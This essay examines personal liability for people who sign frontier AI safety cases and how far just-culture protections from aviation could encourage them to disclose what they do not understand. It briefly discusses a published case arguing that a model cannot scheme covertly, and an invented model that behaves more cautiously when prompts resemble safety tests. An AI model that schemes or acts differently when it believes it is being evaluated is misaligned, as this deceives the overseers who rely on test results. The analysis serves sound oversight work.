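# Personal liability for AI safety-case signatories and the disclosure of what is not understood

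## What a safety-case signatory signs, and what counts as a gap in understanding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other dangerous industries took it up later. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The signatory is the named person who approves a safety case and may have to answer for it. Personal liability is a penalty that falls on the signatory and not only on the employer: a fine, a professional ban, a damages award or a criminal sentence.

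Personal liability that could end a signatory's career may lead her to read the safety case more closely and demand more tests. It may also lead her to delete any sentence beginning "we do not understand why", because a prosecutor could later quote it in court. Which effect is stronger depends partly on exactly what she signs and what kind of ignorance she would have to admit.

### The parts of a safety case

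*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities and so could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and reports from outside attackers. The scope sets who may use the model and how much it may improve before the developer has to write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

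Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances), and that this model fell short on at least one of them. The evidence came from tests on stand-in tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines the case in detail from outside the company, and its findings show what gaps can look like in practice.

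### Who signs, and what follows

The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to give or refuse approval. Feakins and colleagues use safety engineering's older name for this decision-maker, the "risk owner" or duty holder, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation allows the risk owner to accept a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

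So the signature means that the signatory finds the argument good enough and accepts what remains unresolved, not that the system is safe without qualification. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who developed a stricter method for such arguments called Assurance 2.0, recommend in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that evaluators close with a written "sentencing statement" setting out their understanding of the system and its issues, their assessment of the case, and their decision. Without something like it, a signature can show little more than that the document reached the signatory, a result safety engineers call "paper safety".

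A signature creates legal liability only if some rule attaches a consequence to approving the system or to making a false statement in the document. Such rules differ by country and industry, and AI law has only begun to settle who must sign. Engineers disagree about how much responsibility individuals should bear. The external review by Barrett and colleagues recommends that the organisation act as author of the case, within a no-blame culture. This is barely compatible with having a named person give final approval, because she would still have to fear blame when the engineers who supply her information would not.

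### How engineers write down doubt

Safety engineers call a recognised shortfall in the evidence or reasoning behind a safety claim an assurance deficit. A defeater is a more specific reason why a claim, or a step leading to it, might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. In the paper's example, a team needs to show that its method for judging test results is sound, and cites the method's good record on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, that record is no evidence that the method is sound for the changed parts.

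Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to record how they answered each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to record defeaters and adds that the written reasons matter most when the team dismisses one, because a reviewer can then audit the dismissal.

Some doubts remain after all this. For example, a designer may build a machine to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that no more than two will occur on any expected mission. The possibility that three will occur is a residual doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, the team estimates the doubt's likelihood and consequences, then decides whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the team make this decision consciously and record it in the case.

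The procedure works less well when the doubt comes from not understanding the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a template case about cyberattacks. One claim in the template is that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The paper supposes a residual doubt about whether monitoring would be fast enough. Assurance 2.0 then calls for a risk assessment, but because the attack is new, nobody can say with much authority how likely or how harmful it is. The paper tentatively suggests putting more weight on resilience. A signatory can list such a doubt but may be unable to give an honest estimate of the risk.

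Confidence in a safety argument is separate from the claim the argument supports, even when both involve probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster. The forecaster's claim is "sunny all day tomorrow", and the fact that such forecasts come true nineteen times in twenty is a measure of how reliable the forecasting is. Likewise, "this system does not pose unacceptable risk" is a claim, and how far to trust the argument for it should be assessed separately.

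The same researchers examined a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent and each deserves confidence p, confidence in the whole is p⁷, so 95% confidence in the whole requires a p of about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so that seven equal doubts must total no more than 5%, and it gives nearly the same answer. When the researchers tried lower illustrative values, with 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three pieces of evidence, multiplication gave a confidence of 0.2 in the fragment and the cautious method gave zero. They warn that the result depends on this structure, and that several independent lines of support for one claim might give higher confidence, but a full safety case also has far more than seven parts.

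A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim that warrants modest confidence and a weaker claim that warrants more. If a signatory signs a claim of "no unacceptable risk" without stating a level of confidence, readers can't tell how much doubt there is about it.

### Listed, omitted and unexamined gaps

A gap in understanding is something relevant to safety that the developer cannot explain or has not been able to test, and it may have no known fix. Many assurance deficits are more routine, such as a missing report or a test run on the wrong version, and the developer can usually fix these with time and money.

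Bloomfield and Rushby supply a way to sort such gaps. On their standard, a case can justify a decision even though doubts remain, provided that the people responsible know about the doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. The standard fails if there may be doubts nobody knows about, or doubts that people know about and have not faced. Add the question of what reaches the page, and there are three kinds of gap:

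- A listed gap is one that the developer knows about and records in the case.
- An omitted gap is one that somebody responsible knows about and leaves out.
- An unexamined gap is one that nobody knows about because nobody looked.

Listing a gap does not resolve it. Google DeepMind named several defeaters to its own scheming case but said the case would still hold in the near future. The external reviewers objected that the company neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They could not establish, however, whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had meant it as research. Naming the defeaters may be enough for a research paper, but a signatory who has to accept the risk needs more.

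Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding kind of list in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The decision-maker would keep a register of what she does not understand and, for each entry, judge separately how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. For example, she may not know how a test works but need only its result. They call this "felicitous ignorance", and she can record it and move on. If her decision does depend on what she does not understand, she must come to understand it, rely on someone else's understanding and justify doing so, or decline to decide.

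These seem the right two questions, but there is little evidence that the register works. A team of four tried the method for twelve weeks on a fictional robotics company. Writing the statements made them admit that they still did not understand parts of a case they had built themselves, which is encouraging. But they designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding without running them, and no one in the trial faced a penalty. A signatory who does face a penalty has a reason to mark an awkward gap as irrelevant to her decision, and she makes that judgement herself.

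Omission can also be subtle. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe safety cases that are coherent only because their writers suppressed something. They suggest that reviewers check whether a case drops the views of dissenting experts, sets the system boundary so that it just excludes a problem, or admits a doubt in one paragraph and ignores it in the conclusion. A doubt ignored this way is still a listed gap, but the effect is close to omitting it.

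The people who build a system are badly placed to find unexamined gaps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that a team writing a safety case is reasoning towards a conclusion it already wants, and they propose having opponents argue against it, as prosecution and defence do in court. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant said the reviewers found it because they had a different frame of mind, with no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

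An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company knew of a gap and left it out of its safety case or never looked for it. Reviewers of the DeepMind case expected an analysis of hazards and the safety requirements that follow from it. The company had published neither, and they could not tell whether the documents existed. Any rule that punishes hiding a gap more severely than failing to find it must therefore rely on evidence from inside the company, such as messages, drafts and test logs.

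### Reporting an error, attesting a claim, disclosing a limit

Much of the argument about signatories borrows from other professions, and it often treats three different acts as the same. A pilot who says she descended below her assigned altitude is reporting her own error. A chief executive who certifies that the company's accounts are accurate is attesting that a claim is true. A safety-case signatory who writes that nobody can explain one of the model's behaviours is disclosing a limit of knowledge.

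An error report describes a mistake somebody has already made, whereas a disclosed limit may involve no mistake, because the engineers may have done everything that anyone knows how to do. Just culture, the rule that protects people who report honest errors but does not excuse gross negligence or wilful violations, developed to deal with errors. It is a separate question whether it should also protect someone who admits ignorance and then releases the system anyway. Attestation differs from both because the signatory vouches that a claim is true.

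The signatory of a safety case vouches that the system is safe enough and, in the same document, admits that she does not fully understand it. These statements are consistent if she has examined the gap in her understanding and has grounds for accepting it, but after an accident a hostile reader may still see a contradiction.

### Four standards of fault

The law also has to settle how blameworthy a person must be before it penalises her. Legal systems word the standards differently, but in outline:

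- Strict liability: she is liable for the harm however careful she was and whatever she knew.
- Negligence: she failed to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would have taken.
- Recklessness: she was aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and went ahead.
- Knowledge: she actually knew the fact that matters, for instance that a statement she signed was false.

The effect of a gap in understanding on the signatory's liability depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, admitting the gap does not change whether she is liable, though it may affect the penalty. Under negligence, failing to look for it can itself be the fault. Recklessness and knowledge depend on her state of mind, so a gap she has listed is written proof that she was aware of it. If she never examined the gap, she has at least the start of a defence, unless the court treats deliberate avoidance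 as knowledge.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model, and a director must sign its safety case. AI systems designed most of the pipeline that trained the model. They chose the filters for the training data and wrote the code that scored the model's answers. Human engineers approved the changes largely because the test results improved.

She knows of one unexplained behaviour. During long programming tasks, the model occasionally creates a small file that nobody asked for. Her engineers can reproduce this but cannot say why it happens. She suspects a second because an engineer once told her that the model seems more cautious when a prompt resembles a published safety test, but nobody has checked. She could also commission an audit of the AI-written scoring code, which might reveal a third or find nothing.

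The way the company trained the model puts her in a worse position than most signatories. Every signatory relies on other people's understanding, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues allow this if she can justify trusting those who produced the part she cannot follow. In their example, a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. In the hypothetical company, that chain may end at an AI system, with no person in it who understands the scoring code.

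The unexplained files are a listed gap if she writes them down and an omitted gap otherwise. Her suspicion is harder to classify. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would have her record even unease, investigate it, and treat any doubt that remains as a defeater. A court would ask what she was aware of, and one engineer's remark might be enough for recklessness while falling well short of knowledge. She cannot list the third behaviour, because nobody has seen it and it may not exist. She can still write that the audit was available, that the company did not run it, and why. This turns part of an unexamined gap into a listed one, but it also puts on record that she had the choice.

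## The case for protecting people who disclose

How much the director writes down will depend partly on what she expects to happen to her afterwards. Supporters of just culture believe that people in dangerous jobs have much of the information that could prevent accidents, and that they stop sharing it once somebody punishes them for doing so.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers see hazards that their managers do not, including those caused by their own mistakes. The law can require them to report these hazards, but it can't easily make them report well. Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, receives about 10,000 aviation reports in a normal year, nearly all about unintentional mistakes and events, according to its guide *Just culture*. Reporting is compulsory, but the amount of detail in a report about someone's own conduct depends on how willing that person is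 to share it, and such reports often contain information the agency could not have learned otherwise.

Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors but not from making them. After an airliner crash in New Zealand in 1995 killed four people but not the pilots, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a manslaughter case. Other pilots sued to stop them and lost. Pilots then began disabling the recorders on their own flights, until the country changed its law. Disabling the recorders did more damage than silence would have, because later investigators could not recover what the recorders would have captured.

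People may keep quiet because they feel powerless as well as because they are afraid. Dekker also describes an anaesthetist who gave a patient a second dose of a paralysing drug instead of its antidote, because the two vials lay side by side with the same yellow labels and caps. The patient came to no harm. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he found that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none had spoken up. Dekker suspects that they felt unable to change their working conditions. If so, a promise not to punish them would not have been enough. He also cites a reported 50% drop in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss, but a single before-and-after comparison is not enough to establish the case for protection.

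### Where to draw the line

The psychologist James Reason thought that an organisation had to build its safety culture in a particular order. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by GAIN Working Group E, a group from the aviation industry and governments, he says it should first agree on the line between blameless and unacceptable acts. Once staff trust that line, they become willing to report errors and near misses. This reporting culture, as Reason calls it, gives the organisation a memory to learn from. He rejected the older slogan of a "no-blame culture" because it did not deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. Aviation organisations that had tried to draw the line judged only about a tenth of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, so in principle staff could report the rest without fear.

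To classify an act, Reason proposes that investigators ask whether the person intended harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke workable rules. If none of these applies, they use his substitution test. They describe the events, as they appeared at the time, to people with the same kind of job and comparable experience, and ask whether those people would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual achieves little, since the next person in the job would probably do the same.

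The test works less well for a signatory. Few people have signed a safety case for a frontier model, and those who have may work under the same pressure to release. If all of them would have signed, our director passes the test, even if the whole industry is careless. James Reason would say the fault then lies in the system. That may be right, but she is one of the few people who can change the system.

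David Marx, a consultant with a law degree, adapted the idea for American hospitals. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, set out four kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. By 2007, in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, he was using three:

- Human error is inadvertent, as when a driver drifts above the speed limit without noticing.
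- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that adds risk, such as doing a task from memory.
- Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

An interviewee in Relias Media's *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* recommends correcting mistakes and bad habits without punishment but not tolerating recklessness, regardless of how much harm results in either case. Drawing on Marx's work, GAIN Working Group E say harm should not matter because people can control what they intend, but not when an error will happen or how badly it will turn out. An employee who should have known of a risk but did not is negligent, but this approach would not punish them. The guide quotes two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, who wrote in 1983 that a person unaware of a danger arguably does not deserve blame and cannot be deterred.

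This complicates using just culture to encourage disclosure of what engineers do not understand. Marx's division makes awareness of the risk the main sign of guilt, so someone who applied it mechanically might treat the director who writes "we cannot explain these files" more harshly than a director who never looked. But recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. The disclosing director's protection therefore depends on whether she gave good reasons for accepting the gap, and somebody has to judge those reasons.

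### Who draws it

Dekker thinks that Reason and Marx focus too much on where to draw the line between culpable and blameless acts. In his view, no act is culpable in itself, and people decide afterwards that it was. He thinks the decision trees leave all the hard judgements open, because asking whether someone showed "reasonable care" only raises the question of what was reasonable and who decides.

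Dekker's example is a British surgeon in New Zealand whose patients died during or just after operations. Prosecutors treated three of the deaths as manslaughter. Dekker points out that the same deaths could be seen as a failure to check surgeons' skills regularly, to help foreign doctors adjust to local practice, or to give the surgeon qualified assistants (he had only medical students). Each description leads to a different remedy. If everyone settles on "crime", the court punishes the surgeon, and the hospital may go on giving surgeons medical students as assistants.

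One can accept this without accepting that culpability is entirely a social construction. A surgeon who operates drunk seems culpable whatever language we use. Dekker's practical point survives either way: people will not disclose much if they cannot predict who will judge them. He considers several alternatives to an ordinary prosecutor:

- A judge of instruction could review the prosecutor's case before it goes ahead.
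- A prosecutor who works inside the regulator would know the industry, but the regulator may want to hide its own part in the accident.
- A professional disciplinary board would have the expertise, but it might sacrifice an individual to protect the profession's reputation.

Others in the just-culture movement disagree with him about prosecutors. In *The Just Culture Journey in Europe*, Van Dam, Kovacova and Licu accept that calling for blanket immunity was a mistake. They argue that because gross negligence is a matter of criminal law, only a prosecutor should decide whether it has occurred, not a supervisor or a chief executive. Finland does something in between. A team of experts at Traficom first assesses any report that suggests intent or gross negligence, and the agency may then issue a warning, cancel a permit or go to the police.

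The director has more reason than a pilot to worry about this, because AI development has no licensing board to judge her, and her own company could have a motive to blame her for an accident or to protect her from the consequences. An expert panel like Finland's would at least understand what an unexplained behaviour is, though its members would have to come from outside the few companies that build such systems.

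### What European law protects

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs safety reporting in civil aviation, just culture means not punishing "front-line operators or other persons" for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training". It does not extend to "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". The regulation covers the person who makes a report and anyone the report mentions. As adopted in 2014, it gives them three main protections:

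- Member states may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that they know about only because someone reported it.
- Nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- Their employer may not penalise them on the basis of what the reporter disclosed.

All three protections lapse in cases of wilful misconduct. They also lapse if someone seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails in her professional duty of care, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. The ban on proceedings does not override national criminal law or stop victims from suing. Someone who has a duty to report an event and deliberately does not also loses protection, even if a colleague's report mentions her. *Protection of the information source*, the British version of the relevant article, keeps largely the same protections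 and exceptions.

Aviation law focuses on pilots, but it also covers situations closer to those of safety-case signatories. Staff can voluntarily report anything they perceive as a potential hazard, so a report need not describe an error. The European Union also requires reports from aircraft designers and from anyone who signs an airworthiness review certificate or releases an aircraft to service. Aviation law therefore already protects what some signatories report, but this protection does not cover their decision to sign.

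It comes closest to protecting decisions in its preamble, which covers regulators' staff who analyse reports. They may fear prosecution if an accident later shows that they misjudged a report, so the European Union asks member states not to prosecute them for decisions that were appropriate on the information available at the time. A similar rule for safety-case signatories would be easy to draft, but signatories, unlike regulators' staff, may earn more when they approve something.

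The manifesto in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) sets out how Europe's air traffic organisation now understands the idea. Its five commitments are to let people speak up without fear of unfair blame, support those involved in accidents, reject gross negligence and wilful misconduct, look at the whole system, and make the right action the easy one. It is for every industry and role, including management. *Just Culture* (Licu, Cioponea and Shorrock, 2023) describes a companion policy for prosecutors, which EUROCONTROL's Provisional Council endorsed in 2018. The policy would limit criminal charges to gross negligence and wilful misconduct and, where national law allows, spare anyone who acted as a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances.

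Organisations can endorse such principles without following them. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior are key* describes healthcare organisations that claim to have a just culture but whose personnel policies set out an unjust disciplinary process.

### What this would mean for the director

Just culture most clearly protects the engineers. The one who reproduced the unexplained files and the one who remarked on the model's caution both passed on a potential hazard, and neither the company nor the state should penalise them for it. Their protection matters a great deal to the director because she can list only what they tell her.

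If she lists the files, her disclosure should have the same protection. Supporters would judge her decision to release the model separately, by asking whether the risk was obvious and whether another competent director who knew what she knew would have released it. An unexplained file is not an obvious danger, so if she had it investigated and gave reasons for going ahead, they would probably not punish her even if the model later caused harm. They would judge the release differently if her engineers had told her that the files contained copied passwords.

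They would punish her for deleting the files from the safety case to get the model approved. The deletion was wilful, and just culture has never covered people who hide what they have a duty to report.

Her suspicion about the model's caution is less clear. Failing to follow up one remark looks like at-risk behaviour, and the usual response would be to correct her and change the procedure so that somebody checks such remarks. The audit of the AI-written scoring code is the hardest of the three. If she declined it because of the cost, without seeing any particular danger, she was at most negligent, and on Marx's approach she goes unpunished. But she might have declined it because she feared that knowing what it found would bring duties or liability, which lawyers and economists call strategic ignorance. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, so a rule that spares negligence will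 also spare some people who avoided knowledge on purpose, and just culture has no good way to identify them.

### Making the company pay

A companion proposal tries to close this gap by shifting the penalty to the company, which would pay for the harm its system causes regardless of what anyone knew. Individuals would be free to say what they do not understand. Just culture does not strictly require this arrangement but is consistent with it. The European Union regulation protects individuals without affecting victims' civil claims, and its preamble calls for penalties on organisations that fail to analyse reports or act on safety deficiencies.

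The company controls the release date and the testing budget, and it receives most of the profit. If it must also pay for accidents, it bears both the gains and the losses from its decisions. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500 million in harm. A company liable for the full amount would avoid an average loss of $5 million, so it should commission the audit. A director with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that in damages, so her average loss from the same risk is only $20,000. Prison or a professional ban would give her more to lose, but those penalties are also the most likely to frighten her into silence.

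Strict liability also removes one of the company's reasons to hide what it did not understand about the files, since admitting it does not increase what the company owes. And victims do not have to find a guilty individual, which might be impossible if no person understood the scoring code.

The proposal also has serious gaps. The harms in frontier safety cases can cost more than the company is worth, in which case it cannot pay for them. Its executives may collect their bonuses and leave years before the company has to pay. The company may also respond to punishment by dismissing whoever wrote the inconvenient sentence, so the proposal works only with a ban on retaliation like the one in European aviation law. And a company that investigates itself may produce evidence against itself, a problem the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen has modelled.

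### A senior person who gains from approval

The main objection is that a signatory's position is very different from a pilot's. A pilot who misreads an altitude makes the mistake in seconds, gains nothing and may die. The director has weeks to decide, can take advice and may receive a bonus if the model ships. Just culture developed to get information from people with little power, and extending it to her could look like a way to excuse executives.

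Defenders of just culture can reply that its protections were never only for junior staff. EUROCONTROL addresses its manifesto to managers as well, and the legal test measures conduct against a person's experience and training, so it is stricter for senior people. A director who has approved ten models has less excuse than one who is approving her first. Dekker objects to holding people accountable for outcomes when they lacked the authority to choose what to do. The director can delay the release, so his objection hardly applies to her. He would want her to answer for what happened by explaining her decision and helping to repair the system that led to it.

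Those judging a signatory can also consider whether she gained personally. GAIN Working Group E reproduces a scheme by the psychologist Patrick Hudson that distinguishes between breaking a rule because it seemed better for the company and breaking it for personal benefit. Under the scheme, breaking a rule for personal benefit leads to a warning letter, and recklessness leads to dismissal. The distinction is hard to apply when a bonus gives the director the same interest as the company, which is a good reason not to pay signatories for approvals.

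## The case for holding a named person liable

Protecting engineers may lead them to record their doubts, but someone still has to read those doubts and act on them. Supporters of personal liability think nobody will do this reliably without something to lose. When several people approve a safety case, each can assume that another has checked the difficult parts. A named person who is liable for the whole case has a reason to ask what is missing while she can still delay the release or pay for more tests.

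Suppose a careful reading costs a reviewer $10,000 in time and lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point. If a sole reviewer would lose $2 million after an accident, reading saves her $20,000 on average, so she reads. If three reviewers would split that loss equally, reading saves each about $6,700, less than it costs, so none reads, though each would benefit if another did.

### The Nimrod's safety case

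On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, finished mid-air refuelling over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds its crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct, in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

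The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years' work. He traced the danger to design changes the manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989. The aircraft's safety case should have caught it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer by then, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*.

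Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary (republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and for many of them it only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

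The customer and the adviser made this easy by approving work they had not checked carefully. QinetiQ, the adviser, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The project team, the customer, put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and signed without reading the reports carefully. It then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

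The manufacturer's own analysis initially listed H73 as a gap, but by the time the project team signed, the gap had in effect been omitted. Promising not to punish the engineers for recording it would have changed little, because they had already recorded it. The process lacked a signatory who would ask how many hazards were still open and refuse to sign until she had read the answer. This makes the Nimrod accident better evidence for personal liability than an accident nobody could have foreseen.

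It still doesn't prove that liability would have worked. Haddon-Cave thought that nearly everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and people who believe an accident won't happen have little fear of being punished for one. Liability might have made the project team read the reports, and the open hazards might then have shaken its confidence, but this is a guess about people who were never in that position.

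### The people the review named

Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for criticism. According to The Independent, five were from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. He criticised some for what they had concealed. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes him as writing that one BAE Systems manager was "prepared to see the customer be given a deliberately misleading impression". He criticised others mainly for not reading, checking or supervising.

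Haddon-Cave thought that cuts and reorganisations at the ministry partly explained the failures of George Baber, who led the project team, and a colleague, but did not excuse them. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while the Nimrods flew more missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. Baber told him that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him from the chain of airworthiness responsibility. Haddon-Cave also criticised the two very senior officers who had run the logistics organisation during those years.

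Baber's position is awkward for supporters of personal liability because the Nimrod already had a named person. He held formal, delegated responsibility for its airworthiness, but his superiors had given him so much other work that safety was no longer his top priority, and fewer people were checking on him. Naming someone makes a difference only if that person has the time and authority to do the job and faces a real prospect of having to answer for it.

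The same chapter gives supporters a better example. In 1998 an air force team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned of low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. Notes of a meeting that September describe these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Management had heard the warnings eight years before the crash and dismissed them. An official who expected to answer personally for a crash would have found them harder to dismiss.

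In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry, which had many safety committees, had become so complex that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. He proposed tightening the lines of responsibility and clearly identifying "duty holders".

### How British military aviation uses duty holders

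The ministry accepted almost all of his recommendations and set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its rule *RA 1020* (current issue November 2024) makes aviation duty holders responsible for air safety within their own areas. Duty holders are "legally accountable individuals" who must keep the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

The lowest of the three tiers of duty holder is usually the commander of an air station or force, the next is a more senior operational commander, and the highest is the head of the service. An officer who cannot bring a risk within the standard using the people and money he has must refer it to his superior, who then has to find the resources, restrict the flying or take on the decision himself.

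A station commander who keeps quiet about a risk he cannot control remains answerable for it, but if he refers it upwards, his superior must share the responsibility or relieve him of it. Such a rule gives anyone who could be held liable a reason to pass bad news on. The superior may prefer not to receive it, but a written referral is hard to ignore and harder to deny later.

A companion rule, *RA 1022*, requires duty holders to appoint a suitably qualified "senior operator" to oversee air safety independently. Duty holders therefore do not have to rely entirely on what their own chain of command chooses to tell them.

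The same system is meant to include a just culture, which Haddon-Cave recommended in the review and the air force has since written into its safety plan. In principle, a just culture is compatible with personal accountability, because it protects reports, while duty holders answer for decisions.

Evidence of how personal liability and disclosure work together is thin. The most detailed comes from RAF Waddington, where an engineer carried out 30 interviews in early 2011 and another 21 in 2016. Staff across the air force filed 10 error reports under an older system in 2008 and more than 1,000 under a new one in the year after the review. The number then grew by about 10% a year. The first jump probably came too early for duty holders to have caused it, and new training and publicity about the crash must have helped. But if fear among accountable commanders had spread to their staff, reporting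 should have fallen later, and instead it kept rising.

The interviews were less encouraging. In 2011 many people still expected the air force to look for someone to blame after an accident. Those who had been through an investigation and been treated fairly trusted it more, but by 2016 a single high-profile incident had set that trust back. Some staff thought that colleagues filed reports to protect themselves or to pass difficult problems to managers, as one would expect if reporting moves responsibility upwards. The station commander was now legally accountable for aviation risks but had little or no control over who filled the base's key safety posts. Evidence from one base cannot settle the matter, particularly since the interviews did not separate the effect of naming duty holders from the effects of other changes.

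### The argument applied to AI companies

Giorgos Tsetis applies the argument to AI in a Fortune article, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and remembers lying awake over his legal responsibility for them. He thinks this liability made him a better manager because he worried about risks that the safety checklist didn't tell him to test for. He says that executives who are personally liable make sure they hear about problems early, before anyone below them can play the problems down, and become more willing to delay a product.

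Tsetis contrasts this with AI executives, who may make billions from a decision while their companies pay any fine. He also points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be personally responsible. American securities law has allowed this since the 1930s, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Tsetis invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Liability could cost those companies money, but he also expects it to win them public trust, so his investments do not clearly bias him one way. His evidence, however, is one founder's memory of a business that turned out well.

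He would not punish every failure. He wants consequences for leaders who:

- know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway;
- underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings;
- hide problems from regulators or the public.

He leaves it to others to decide whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

The economist Dean Baker goes further, arguing in Common Dreams in September 2026 that criminal liability is the simplest way to control AI companies, partly because he does not trust the Trump administration to regulate them. He thinks existing law would often be enough, and that state prosecutors could use it if, for instance, an AI system broke into a city's traffic controls and caused fatal crashes. He would make companies fully liable for any harm, and their leaders could go to prison if they went ahead, even with testing, without the necessary safeguards.

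Baker compares this with drunk driving. The comparison supports punishing people for taking a risk, because a drunk driver commits an offence even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Elsewhere Baker seems to want punishment to depend on the outcome, as when he writes that executives should pay "a very high price" if they "mess up". A director who released a model without safeguards but caused no harm would be guilty under a law that punishes risk-taking, but not under one that punishes bad outcomes.

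The drink-driving analogy is also weak because drivers have a legal alcohol limit that police can check at the roadside, while nobody has set a comparable limit for an unexplained behaviour in a model. A court would have to decide which safeguards were "necessary", probably after an accident, when the missing one would look obvious.

Under Tsetis's proposal, the director with the unexplained files would probably not be liable if she disclosed them, had them investigated and found no sign of serious danger. She would risk liability if she hid them from a regulator. The engineer's remark about the model's caution might also count as a warning she ignored. Under Baker's proposal, much would depend on whether a jury saw releasing the model with the files unexplained as pressing ahead without safeguards. Neither man says whether a written admission should count in her favour.

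### If ignorance is a defence

The first offence on Tsetis's list is releasing a system that one *knows* to be dangerous. A director who never asks for bad news therefore has a defence, whereas asking early may produce the evidence that would convict her. This conflicts with the argument's assumption that a signatory cannot benefit from not knowing.

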